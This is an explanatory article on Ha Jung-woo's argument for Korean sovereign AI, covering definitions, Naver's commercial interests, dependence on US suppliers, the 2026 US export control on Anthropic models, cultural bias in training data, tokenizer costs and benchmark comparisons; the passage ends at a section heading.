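# Ha Jung-woo's case for sovereign AI in South Korea, 2023 to 2025

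## Who Ha Jung-woo is and what he meant by sovereign AI

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean computer scientist who worked for ten years at Naver, the country's largest internet company, and in June 2025 became the president's first senior secretary for AI. From 2023 until that appointment, he argued in public that Korea must keep its own large AI models, along with the data and computing power they need. This goal is usually called sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to develop and run AI under its own control. Ha argued that dependence on American technology companies is risky, that a country should control its own data, that foreign models carry foreign values, and that Korean industry needs the technology to compete. People who share the goal still disagree about how much of an AI system a country has to build at home, and much of Ha's case depends on the answer.

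### Career and posts

Ha studied computer engineering at Seoul National University and joined Naver's research arm, Naver Labs, in 2015. According to *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*, a newspaper profile in Asia Economy, he led Clova AI Research from 2017 and became head of Naver AI Lab, which did the company's longer-term research, in October 2020. By July 2023 he headed the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that makes and sells the group's AI models. The speaker's biography in the US-Asia Technology Management Center's *Toward Asia's AI Capital* (2025) credits him with leading the development of HyperCLOVA X, the Korean-centred family of large language models (AI systems that read and write text) that Naver launched in August 2023.

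While working at Naver, Ha also chaired the AI and data division of a presidential committee on digital government from 2022 to 2025. His lecture slides on very large AI models and Korea's response to them, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* (Ha, 2024), also list him as the leader of a task force on such models in the public sector and a member of a science ministry committee for strategic technologies. He therefore advised the state on using large models while he worked for a company that sold them. On 15 June 2025, the office of President Lee Jae-myung announced his appointment as a senior presidential secretary (BizHankook, *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*), and he left Naver.

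### Where he made the case

Ha made his case mostly by talking. Asia Economy's profile has him at more than 40 events in some months and describes him as the industry's representative voice. These are the main items:

- October 2022: a lecture on very large models. Choi, in *Ha Jung-woo, Head of Naver AI Lab*, reported his account of how they work and why they make good business. Sovereignty does not come up in it. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.
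- 17 May 2023: a lecture at a business forum in Seoul, where he warned against technological dependence on Microsoft and Google. "We must be able to maintain super-large AI technology ourselves," Asia Economy (2023) quoted him as saying.
- 2023: the book *AI War*, on the prospects of Korean AI after ChatGPT. A newspaper extract, Asia Economy's *AI Battle Among Meta, Google, and Amazon... What About Korea?*, appeared in July.
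- 17 April 2024: a social media post against Stanford University's AI Index, which had found no foundation model in Korea. saebeomi (2024), in *Jungwoo Ha Naver Cloud AI Innovation Center Director and Naver Future AI*, a blog, preserves part of it: "We are fighting on the front line of the battlefield without gunfire."
- April 2024: the lecture slides, probably from the 19th, since Ha noted on one of them that Meta's Llama 3 had come out the night before.
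- August 2024: an interview with the regulatory news service MLex, published as Yoo (2024), in *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*.
- 2025: a sequel to the book. The bookseller's description in Librairie Coréenne's *AI War 2.0* already introduces Ha by his government title.

The complaint about Stanford had some basis. *소버린 AI 동향 및 R&D에 대한 시사점* (Kim, 2024), a study of sovereign AI from the state research institute ETRI, cites a count of 11 large Korean models from 2021 to 2023 missing from the American dataset behind the index. The slides are the best record of Ha's own wording because reporters paraphrased most of his talks.

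### How a foundation model comes about

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that companies then adapt to many uses. Koreans usually call the biggest ones hyperscale AI. In the October 2022 lecture, Ha named two techniques that had made them possible. One is self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without a person supplying the right answers. A language model, for instance, is trained by predicting the next word of a text, which already contains the answer. The other is the transformer, a model design from 2017 that can handle very large amounts of data and that engineers can stack in many layers. For Ha, the commercial attraction was that a company with such a model no longer has to build a separate one for each service.

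In the 2024 slides, he divided the training into three stages. He called the first, pre-training, the broth. The model works through text, usually hundreds of billions to trillions of words, and becomes a generalist. He called the second, supervised fine-tuning, the cooking. Developers train the generalist further on a small amount of high-quality material, usually thousands to tens of thousands of examples, to make it a specialist in a field such as finance. Ha added that fine-tuning requires partners who know the field. The last stage begins when the model goes into service. Through reinforcement learning, the model then learns from users' reactions to favour the kind of answer they liked.

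Pre-training took most of the money and chips in those years, but a country can skip it. Meta and others let anyone download a pre-trained model, so a Korean company could start with an American model and do the later training itself. Whether the result would still be sovereign AI depends on the definition.

### Competing definitions

The strict wording in common use comes from Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the GPUs, the chips used to train and run large AI models. In *What Is Sovereign AI?*, a post on Nvidia's blog from early 2024, Lee defined the term as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Yoo used almost the same words in the interview with Ha, but as the reporter's explanation, not as something Ha had said. The definition is less strict about hardware than it sounds, since Lee's examples of national infrastructure,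 from France to Singapore, are computers full of Nvidia chips.

Naver's corporate position was looser. NAVER Cloud's essay *Sovereign AI, a crucial challenge of the AI era* (19 August 2024) starts from a nation's ability to develop and run AI that reflects its own culture and values, using its own data and infrastructure, but concedes that countries differ in what they can manage. It argues that the test should be whether the models a country uses reflect its ethical and cultural norms, sustain its growth and foster diversity, not whether they were built with local technology. A country could therefore meet the test with a model bought from a foreign company such as Naver.

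Eight months later, Naver Cloud's chief executive, Kim Yoo-won, took a harder line. After the Korean telecoms company KT announced that it would develop sovereign AI with Microsoft, Kim called it absurd, in Asia Economy's *Yoo Won Kim, Naver Cloud CEO*, to import foreign technology and rebrand it as sovereign.

In these years, Ha explained the purpose of sovereign AI more than what would qualify as sovereign AI. His slide presents it as a concept for preventing cultural subordination, beyond the technological and economic kinds, and for strengthening the diversity of AI across the world. He plainly wanted Korean companies to train large models themselves, but BizHankook summarised his view as a preference for catching up quickly and turning existing techniques into successful services over developing every technique at home. He gave an explicit definition only later, in a September 2026 speech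 as vice-chair of the government's AI strategy committee, reported by Choi (2026) in *하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다*. That definition covers everything from electric power to the use of AI, and allows foreign partners to fill gaps as long as Korea takes the lead.

Kim thought the competing definitions were adding to the confusion and proposed three levels instead. Data sovereignty means that data stays in the country under that country's law, and domestic firms may adapt a foreign open-source model to the local language and values. Model sovereignty means that domestic firms develop and run the model with their own technology. Technology sovereignty means that the state and domestic firms can also build AI for defence and other public purposes, and can keep developing it as the field advances. In Ha's kitchen analogy, data sovereignty requires only cooking at home, and model sovereignty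 also requires making the broth there. Ha wanted model sovereignty for Korea, though Naver usually offered other countries something closer to data sovereignty.

### Where the term came from

The earliest news article found to use the phrase "sovereign AI" appeared on the British site WalesOnline on 22 February 2023. Jang (2025), in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, found it by collecting all 485 articles in the news database Nexis Uni that contained the phrase. The phrase may be older, because a search for an English phrase in news articles would miss company documents and the Korean-language press. Jang also found that Nvidia played a central role in shaping and spreading the term. One account credits it to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. Caulfield, in *NVIDIA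 CEO*, reported that speech under a headline about sovereign AI. Huang had already spoken of "sovereign AI clouds" on an earnings call in November 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why countries are in a race to build AI factories*.

Naver used similar terms before it adopted the phrase "sovereign AI". On 31 May 2023 Sung Nako, the company's head of hyperscale AI, called home-built AI a matter of digital sovereignty, according to Daum's *Locally developing large-scale AI is matter of digital sovereignty* (2023). A month later Naver wrote in a press release of securing "AI sovereignty". Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, a Naver Cloud text on a European Commission website, uses the exact phrase and defines sovereign AI as infrastructure and a model that let a country or company fully own and control its data. The text is undated, but it must be later than August 2023 because it mentions the launch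 of HyperCLOVA X that month. It is probably older than 17 January 2024, when Asia Economy's *Naver Recognized for 'Korean AI' Sovereignty... Joins 'European AI Alliance'* reported that the alliance's site was presenting the model as an example of trusted AI.

Naver was very likely using the phrase "sovereign AI" before the Dubai speech. Ha was making the argument by May 2023, although the report of his lecture that month does not contain the phrase. He was using it by April 2024 at the latest. Nvidia made the idea famous and gave it its most quoted definition.

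### Naver's business in sovereign AI

Naver also had a commercial interest in sovereign AI. In a September 2023 lecture, which Naver published, its finance chief, Kim Nam-sun, said the company would supply its language model in Korea first, and then train it on the languages of countries that had no such model of their own.

Saudi Arabia became the main customer. In October 2023 Naver won a $100 million contract there for a digital twin platform (a virtual copy of Riyadh and four other cities). In March 2024 it signed a memorandum with a subsidiary of the oil company Aramco on sovereign AI based on an Arabic language model, as Asia Economy's *Only Sovereign AI Survives... Local Champions Succeed Globally* reported. In September it signed a preliminary agreement with the Saudi data and AI authority that covered an Arabic model, data centres, cloud services and robots, according to KED Global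 (2024). The Korea Times (2024) expected Naver's regional headquarters to become the hub for the country's sovereign AI. Unlike the digital twin contract, however, the agreements on language models were still statements of intent.

Ha helped sell sovereign AI. One of his April 2024 slides presents it as Naver's way into foreign markets. In January 2024 he told Asia Economy that Europe had no large platforms of its own, and so "there are many areas where Naver can target". He told Yoo that Naver's range, from cloud services to custom models, had helped it win contracts in countries wary of American and Chinese technology. MLex's summary of the same interview, *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024), reports him as saying that Naver was pushing the concept "as a business model". The wording is MLex's paraphrase, but the claim fits his slides.

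Critics can object that Ha had a conflict of interest, since he urged Korea to back home-built models while working for a leading maker of them. Asia Economy's article on the export strategy reported a suggestion that the growing importance of domestic models might make government support easier to get.

The objection is a good reason to check Naver's claims. In the September 2023 lecture, Kim Nam-sun said that only five companies had designed a language model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A chart in Ha's slides shows models of that size from at least seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Baidu and Huawei. All of those models were about a year old or more by then.

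Naver's definition of sovereign AI changed with its business. The company used a loose definition in August 2024, when it was courting foreign governments, and a strict one in April 2025, when a domestic rival teamed up with Microsoft. By June 2026 it had joined an Nvidia-led coalition on open models, and NAVER Cloud (2026) wrote that such models fit sovereign AI if a customer runs them on its own data and infrastructure. The strict definition is also hard to reconcile with Naver's exports, because a Saudi ministry that runs a Naver model has exchanged an American supplier for a Korean one. Naver can answer that it puts the data centre in the customer's country and trains the model on the customer's data. That gives the customer control of the data, but the customer still depends on Naver for the model.

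None of this makes Ha's arguments false. Anyone can investigate whether a foreign supplier can raise its prices, or whether a foreign model gets Korean history wrong, without knowing who paid his salary. The other parties aren't neutral either. Nvidia sells the chips, and Kim, writing at a state research institute, recommended that such institutes develop multimodal and defence models.

The best-known case gives little support to the worry that Ha would favour his old employer, Naver, in office. Herald Business reported that Naver Cloud was eliminated from the national foundation model project, the government's competition to fund home-built models. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, officials refused to reinstate the company because its entry contained components from Qwen, a Chinese model family, even though Naver said it could replace them with its own at any time.

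## Dependence on US technology companies and control of data

Ha gave the fullest version of his dependence argument at the business forum in Seoul on 17 May 2023. The Asia Business Daily, Asia Economy's English edition, reported it as a handful of separate remarks. Put in order, they make an argument in four steps:

1. While foreign technology companies compete for customers, they keep their AI services good.
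2. A few of them come to dominate the market.
3. They no longer have to keep the quality up, and they can charge more.
4. By then the country depends on their technology, and even its government has trouble managing them.

Ha wanted Naver, Kakao (the maker of Korea's main messaging app) and the telecoms companies SKT and KT to work together to build a competitive Korean AI industry before that happened. He saw an early sign of the struggle in OpenAI's new brand policy, which barred other companies from naming their products "something-GPT".

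Ha's argument depends heavily on the third step, because a company with most of the market can exploit its customers only if they find it hard to leave. Ha cited the app store as evidence that this happens.

### The app-store precedent

Ha said that after Google took over the app market, Koreans experienced an "app toll increase", referring to the commission Google takes on sales inside apps. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Compete Fairly with Big Tech by Removing Sandbags*, other speakers at the forum used the same example to argue that Korea should build up its AI before foreign companies took the lead.

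In September 2020 Google announced that all apps selling digital goods would have to use its payment system and pay a 30 per cent commission. Until then it had enforced this only for games, and Korean webtoon, music and video apps had mostly used cheaper payment methods. After protests Google postponed the change and halved the rate on a developer's first $1 million of yearly revenue. On 31 August 2021 South Korea's National Assembly passed the world's first law banning app stores from forcing developers to use their payment systems. Google then allowed other systems but cut its commission by only four percentage points for developers who used them, and card processing fees could cancel out the saving. In 2022 it acted against apps that linked to outside payment pages, and Korean companies passed the cost on to customers. Naver's webtoon service raised the price of a "cookie", its unit of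 credit, from 100 won to 120 won on Android phones.

The episode fits Ha's argument, including the part about the state. Parliament passed a law specifically against the practice, but users still paid more. In October 2023, five months after the lecture, the communications regulator announced that it planned to fine Google 47.5 billion won (about $35 million).

Ha's case is complicated by the fact that Korea already had a domestic rival to Google's store. Naver and the three big telecoms companies had merged their app shops into One Store in 2016, and One Store cut its standard commission to 20 per cent in 2018. Google still imposed its 30 per cent commission. A domestic alternative limits a foreign company's prices only if customers are willing to switch, so a Korean model would have to be good enough to attract them to serve Ha's purposes.

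The analogy between app stores and AI models is also loose. A developer who leaves Google's store loses the customers who shop there, but a company that uses an AI model over the internet can often send the same requests to another supplier after some testing. Switching is harder once the company has fine-tuned a supplier's model or built its software around it, and harder still if the model comes bundled with office programs and cloud storage. Ha's comparison is strongest for these bundles, which Microsoft and Google, the two companies he named, both sell.

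Prices fell at first. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens (tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes), and GPT-4o in May 2024 at $5. This is consistent with Ha's argument, because he expected good terms for as long as the companies were competing. They still were in June 2026, when ZDNet Korea reported on Anthropic's Claude pushing Google's Gemini out of second place in the Korean market. But nobody has yet seen the third step happen with AI models.

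### Price, access and data

Ha's lecture was about price and quality, but dependence also carries the risks of losing access and exposing data. These problems have different remedies. Competition between foreign suppliers is enough to hold down prices, but it gives little protection against a cut-off if all the suppliers answer to the same government. Data can leak or fall under foreign law even when the service is cheap and works perfectly. Protecting data depends on who runs the machines and which courts can give that operator orders.

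Ha's recorded remarks contain little about data security, and the reports of the May 2023 lecture contain nothing about it. Most of the argument comes from the corporate texts and product plans of Naver, which was trying to win customers.

The main product was NeuroCloud. Normally, when a ministry or a bank uses a large language model, its questions and documents go to the supplier's data centre and the answers come back. The supplier decides how long to keep this data. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model to catch people trying to get round the model's safeguards (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Customers who objected could only stop using the model.

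With NeuroCloud, Naver installs the servers that run HyperCLOVA X inside the customer's own data centre, so the customer can use the model without sending its data elsewhere. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Knocks on the 'Dream Market', Facing Off Against Big Tech* described the plan in July 2023, ahead of a launch that October, and contrasted it with American companies that made customers accept their standard policies. A year later, NAVER Cloud promised that customers would have complete control over sensitive work and could comply with local laws on where data must stay.

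Keeping servers in South Korea only partly protects data from foreign control if a foreign company operates them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Customers can reduce this exposure by using a Korean operator or by running the system without outside help.

Customers can keep control of their data without using a Korean-built model. They can use any model whose owner lets them install it, including the American and Chinese models that anyone can download. In 2023, the best-known American companies kept their strongest models in data centres of their own choosing. That was a good reason to buy Naver's NeuroCloud, but it is a much weaker reason for a country to train its own model from scratch.

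### Comparative advantage and the price of rice

Economists' standard objection to building at home what others already sell is comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain when each specialises in what it does relatively well and buys the rest. Korea makes some of the world's best memory chips, so it could sell those and buy AI from abroad.

NAVER Cloud raised this objection to its own case in its August 2024 essay. It replied that models trained mostly on American data would wear away other cultures. It also argued that language models improve as people use them, so the leader attracts more users and pulls further ahead, and countries that buy from it may lose their economic independence. Ha's colleague Sung Nako had said in May 2023 that "the ladder will be kicked away" if Korea failed to build its own AI, Daum reported.

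This is the old infant-industry argument, in which a country shelters a young industry until it can compete. It is respectable economics, but it requires that the industry eventually compete without shelter. The essay asserts that use improves the models but doesn't show by how much, and a small effect would not prevent anyone from competing.

At Ha's forum, Kim Young-jun of SK Telecom said that Korea is not a large country, so developing expensive technology for it is not cost-effective. He said the government would do better to help Korean companies sell abroad than to keep Korean-language data from foreign companies. Like everyone else on the panel, he still wanted public money.

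On 20 June 2025, five days after his office announced Ha's appointment, President Lee Jae-myung answered the criticism that sovereign AI is a waste because ChatGPT exists. At the launch of an AI data centre in Ulsan, he said this was like saying "Let's not farm because there's a lot of rice in Vietnam" (Financial News, *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?*, 2025).

Lee's comparison with rice works as an argument for insurance against losing foreign supply. Korea charges a 513 per cent tariff on rice imported above its quota and accepts the higher prices partly because imports can stop. But Korean rice feeds people as well as Vietnamese rice does, while a company that uses a weaker AI model gets worse work from it every day. Relying on a weaker domestic model therefore means losing the work a better foreign model would have done, on top of the money spent on training.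 Lee's comparison doesn't account for that loss or show how much Korea should produce itself.

### Open models as a cheaper way out

One objection to Ha's case is that a country that fears dependence could download an open model and keep it. Remarks at the forum by Kim Kwang-seop, chief technology officer of Kakao's AI research company, Kakao Brain, support this objection. Kim said that lightweight models trained on a lot of data had recently matched large ones, and that open-source developers were getting impressive results much faster than the big companies. He was not arguing with Ha; the panel was discussing a proposal to halt AI development for six months, and Kim doubted that a pause by a few competitors would achieve much. But if he was right, Korea also had less reason to fear depending on those competitors.

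Open models reduce all three risks. They limit what closed suppliers can charge, because customers can switch to an open model. A supplier cannot delete a copy that is already on a Korean server, and the data can stay on that server too.

The best reply for Ha is that a downloaded model becomes outdated. The company that released it may decide not to release the next version, or its government may forbid the release, and a country that has never trained a large model would struggle to continue development alone. This is a good argument for keeping people who know how to do pre-training, but it less clearly justifies running a complete Korean alternative at all times. Naver has moved in this direction, and by 2026 it accepted open models as a basis for sovereign AI.

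### The chips underneath

Domestically built models have mostly run on Nvidia's GPUs. Jang argues that sovereign AI programmes therefore leave the underlying dependence in place. The chips, the software that coordinates them, the licences and the export rules that buyers had to obey all remained under American control. The news coverage she studied showed governments celebrating their autonomy and rarely mentioned these dependencies. Her two-page paper studies how people talk about sovereign AI, so it doesn't measure how much any country would suffer if its chip supply stopped.

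Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official for AI strategy who now runs the research group Decision Tree Research, said in Seoul in June 2026 that policies for independent AI often increase a country's reliance on American chips and infrastructure. ZDNet Korea reported his view that the US government and American companies see this as an opportunity.

The objection is correct, but depending on US chips is a less immediate risk than depending on US models accessed over the internet. Chips that a Korean company has already bought will keep working if Washington bans further sales, while its access to a remote model can be cut off the same day. Owning both the model and the chips gives a country time, perhaps a few years before the hardware is out of date, to find another supplier or settle the dispute. That time is valuable, but it provides much less independence than the word "sovereign" suggests.

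### The June 2026 export control

Three years after the lecture, Korean organisations did lose access to an American model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. Korean organisations that had joined shortly before included the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*), as well as the chipmaker SK Hynix (한, 2026, *美정부, 앤트로픽 첨단 AI '미토스5' 수출통제 해제*).

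On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Accounts of the reason differ. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post report in which officials said the reason was that Anthropic had been slow to name about 50 organisations it had added to Glasswing, including a South Korean telecoms company that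 officials suspected of links to China.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic announced that day that access to both models was back, but in the afternoon neither South Korea's science ministry nor SK Telecom could tell iNews24, a Korean news site, when the Korean members of Glasswing would get Mythos 5 again.

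Anthropic told Korean customers that this was "a very limited case", according to Edaily. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that the case was not so limited. The request also shows why a second American supplier would be a poor safeguard.

By then Ha had left government to run for parliament, unsuccessfully. He wrote on Facebook that "incidents like this can happen at any time" and that Korea should keep cooperating with others while securing capabilities of its own. On 31 August, newly back in office as vice-chair of the president's AI strategy council, he warned that unequal access to the leading models could leave some countries less capable than others, as Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. He therefore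 went further than in his Facebook post, saying that Korea had to maintain its own ability to make frontier models, meaning models as good as the best in the world. He left open whether the existing national foundation model project was the way to do it.

The episode supports Ha's general worry more than his original argument. In 2023 he feared that companies would beat their competitors and then charge what they liked. In 2026 the threat came from a government order, which the supplier opposed, and the market was still competitive. An ordinary Korean model would not have helped much, because the Korean organisations lost access to a capability that no other model had at that level. They could use Anthropic's other models for everyday work throughout.

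Three days after the order, Allen argued that Korea needs guaranteed access to American models and should secure it by supplying things America can't do without, such as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, also wanted Korea to use its chips as leverage, and told Nam that replacing the leading models with Korean ones would be extremely difficult. But Samsung and SK Hynix, which make that memory, lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and when the government began to restore access, it started with Americans. The leverage Korea already had didn't prevent the cut-off, though eighteen days is too short a test to show that leverage is useless.

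The Korean government chose to build its own AI. Financial News reported during the cut-off that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said a country without its own AI would inevitably depend on others. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that on 16 July he announced a Korean model for cybersecurity, due by the end of the year. Developers would make it by training existing Korean models further on security data. Analysts told Park that a true frontier model would take much longer because Korea is short of computing power and lacks experience with training at that scale.

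In the newspaper column *What are the minimum requirements for sovereign AI?*, Im, a finance researcher, sets a more modest standard than Ha did in August. Im asks that a country be able to keep its core AI functions running for a time after a foreign cut-off, hold its data and models under its own law, and switch to another model when necessary. A foreign model running in Korea can meet this standard. Im would require it in defence, finance and public administration, and let everyone else use whatever works best. Bae's plan is closer to Im's standard than to Ha's goal, because it adapts Korea's existing models to one critical job instead of waiting for a Korean model that equals Mythos.

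## Korean language and culture in AI models

Keeping a copy of a good foreign model on a country's own servers could address concerns about price and access, but Ha argued that the model would still carry foreign values and handle Korean badly. He set out the argument about values in a diagram on one of his April 2024 slides. His argument about language rests largely on a claim from his May 2023 lecture that using an English-based model in Korean costs 4.5 times more.

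### The feedback loop

Ha's diagram is a cycle with four steps:

1. Training data carries a society's knowledge, history, values and norms, and most of it comes from English-speaking countries.
2. A model that learns from this data leans towards their culture.
3. Its users keep seeing slanted content. Ha's example is a model that writes "Sea of Japan" for the water Koreans call the East Sea.
4. The slant goes back into the training data, both in text the model wrote and in text by people who have been reading it.

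Each new model would then start from more slanted data than the last. Four months later, Ha told Yoo that AI is "basically a projection of certain values", and that the source of the data determines those values.

The first step is well supported. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language skills, puts English at 41 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use to train models, and Korean at 0.84 per cent. Czech has a larger share than Korean, with about an eighth as many speakers.

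The second step holds for knowledge, as results for Naver's own model show. Naver raised Korean to about a third of the training data for HyperCLOVA X. According to the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), the larger version scored 83 per cent on questions about Korean culture and society, against 68 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, an English-centred model. On a set of questions from English-speaking web users, the Naver model scored 24 per cent, against 37 per cent for Llama. On each set, the model with the larger share of training data from that culture scored higher.

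The evidence on values is less direct. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) cites two 2023 studies for the claim that a model's opinions follow those of the populations that dominate its training data. One of them, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar and colleagues, compared models only with groups of Americans, so it can't show how far the models' opinions are from those of Koreans. Câmara founded a Brazilian company that develops language models, and so has a commercial interest much like Naver's.

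Ha's remark to Yoo was too strong, because developers can also change a model's values after pre-training. His own slides list two Korean datasets from 2023 for this purpose. Developers can use KoSBi, a set of sentences about 72 demographic groups, to train a filter that catches prejudiced output. SQuARe contains about 49,000 sensitive questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers, which people wrote with the help of a Naver model. Both datasets improved the output of OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as Naver's HyperCLOVA, so Koreans can use such data to correct a foreign model too. Câmara argues that later training mostly changes a model's style and leaves its cultural defaults in place. If so, such data would correct particular answers better than a model's general outlook.

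Ha's East Sea example concerns one particular answer. Writers in English usually call the water the Sea of Japan, and a model that imitates them will do the same. Ha named no model or test, but the Korea Economic Institute's *The Sovereign AI Debate and Prospects of "Korean" AI* describes a similar case. Asked who owns Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, ChatGPT answered that the ownership is "disputed", as did the models from Meta and Google in similar terms. This frustrated many Koreans, but Japan does dispute the ownership. A developer could easily make a model give South Korea's position instead, but the developer would then be taking a side rather than correcting a mistake.

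The rest of the loop is more speculative. People who use a slanted model will see slanted content, but Ha's slide includes no evidence that they adopt it in their own writing. For example, a Korean who reads "Sea of Japan" may reject the name.

Naver does feed its models' output directly back into training data. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), Naver's report on a later model, describes good Korean text as scarce. Naver therefore had its existing models rewrite documents and produce new ones, on subjects including law, historical facts and "cultural sentiment". A loop like the one Ha feared could therefore form in a Korean model too, but developers choose what goes back in. In a sample of Naver's raw data, the first round of filtering removed about 90 per cent of the documents, and only 1.4 per cent survived the second. A slant builds up only if it gets through the filters, although those that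 look for well-written text may not catch it.

### The 4.5-times claim

Ha concluded from the 4.5 figure that each language needs its own large model. The Asia Business Daily reported the figure without explaining how it was calculated, but he was probably talking about tokens. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, learns common chunks from sample text. If the sample is mostly English, the tokenizer keeps English words whole but cuts Korean into syllables or smaller pieces. AI companies usually charge by the token, so the same message costs more in Korean. In *Need more efficient tokenizer for Korean*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a Korean user named Park complained of needing three to five times as many tokens as in English.

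Even so, 4.5 was too high for OpenAI's newest models at the time. Câmara ran 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through seven tokenizers. Korean took 3.64 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of Pythia, an open model from 2023, but 2.43 times as many with GPT-4's. GPT-4 had come out two months before Ha's lecture. Ha may have been quoting a figure for an older model, or including other costs such as translation.

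At a ratio of 4.5 Korean tokens to one English token, a request that takes 1,000 tokens in English takes 4,500 in Korean and costs 4.5 times as much. Korean text also more quickly fills the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, roughly that of the standard GPT-4 in 2023, a Korean user could fit in only as much text as takes about 1,780 tokens in English.

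OpenAI cut this penalty sharply in May 2024, when it gave GPT-4o a new tokenizer. Câmara measured the new tokenizer's Korean ratio at 1.36. Later OpenAI models also use this tokenizer, according to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026).

| Token ratio | Korean tokens per English token | Korean cost of a request that costs $1 in English | What 8,000 Korean tokens hold, in English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
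| Ha's figure, May 2023 | 4.5 | $4.50 | about 1,780 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.43 | $2.43 | about 3,290 |
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 1.36 | $1.36 | about 5,880 |

Because token prices also fell, the cost of sending a Korean message equivalent to 1,000 English tokens dropped from about 7.3 cents with GPT-4 at its launch to 0.7 cents with GPT-4o.

The ratios for two Chinese open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, are 1.46 and 1.55. Anthropic and Google don't publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini. A model with a low ratio can still be expensive to use in Korean, because the ratio compares Korean only with the same model's English. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), a study of French, found that Claude's fifth-generation tokenizer split an English text into 84,000 tokens, while others split it into 52,000 to 54,000. The price of processing a whole document is therefore a better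 basis for customers to compare models.

Korean tokenizers still have an advantage. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), Naver reports fitting 2.15 Korean characters into a token, against 1.56 for an OpenAI tokenizer from 2022, which means about 27 per cent fewer tokens for the same text. But Naver achieved this by taking an English-centred tokenizer and replacing its rules for Korean with better ones. Poor handling of Korean was a fault in one component, which both OpenAI and Naver greatly reduced, and it was never a strong reason for every language to have its own large model.

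### HyperCLOVA X against GPT-4

In February 2023 Naver announced that HyperCLOVA X had learned from 6,500 times more Korean than ChatGPT, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Unveils 'HyperCLOVA X'* (2023). Naver's product page later gave the same multiple for GPT-4, which OpenAI released about two weeks after the announcement. Both comparisons can be accurate only if ChatGPT and GPT-4 were trained on the same amount of Korean. OpenAI has not published the amount for either model, so outsiders cannot check the claims.

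Test scores are better evidence of what the extra Korean achieved. Many earlier Korean tests were translations of American ones, which can include questions about American law or slang. In *KMMLU*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a test of the same name from 35,030 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects, taken from original Korean exams, including civil service tests and professional licences. They picked the questions that human candidates most often got wrong. Guessing scores about 25 per cent, and they estimated that a human expert would score at least about 80. Four of the team worked at Naver Cloud.

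The table combines their results with Naver's own figures, all in per cent.

| Test | HyperCLOVA X | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| KMMLU, all subjects | 53.4 | 59.95 |
| KMMLU, questions specific to Korea | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| KMMLU, Korean history | 44 | 35 |
| HAE-RAE Bench, Korean language and culture | 84.1 | 65.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning in English | 53.5 | 64.3 |

GPT-4 was the better model overall, even on exams written in Korean for Koreans. HyperCLOVA X led by a wide margin on Korean vocabulary and culture and clearly led on history, but the two models were nearly tied on the Korea-specific questions as a whole. In its comparison with GPT-4, the Technical Report cited only the Korea-specific KMMLU result, not the overall one.

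None of these scores measures values, the main subject of Ha's loop. KorNAT tests both social values and common knowledge in Korea, but Naver's product page gives only the common knowledge scores, 70.7 for HyperCLOVA X and 38.6 for GPT-4.

### Foreign models and Korean since 2024

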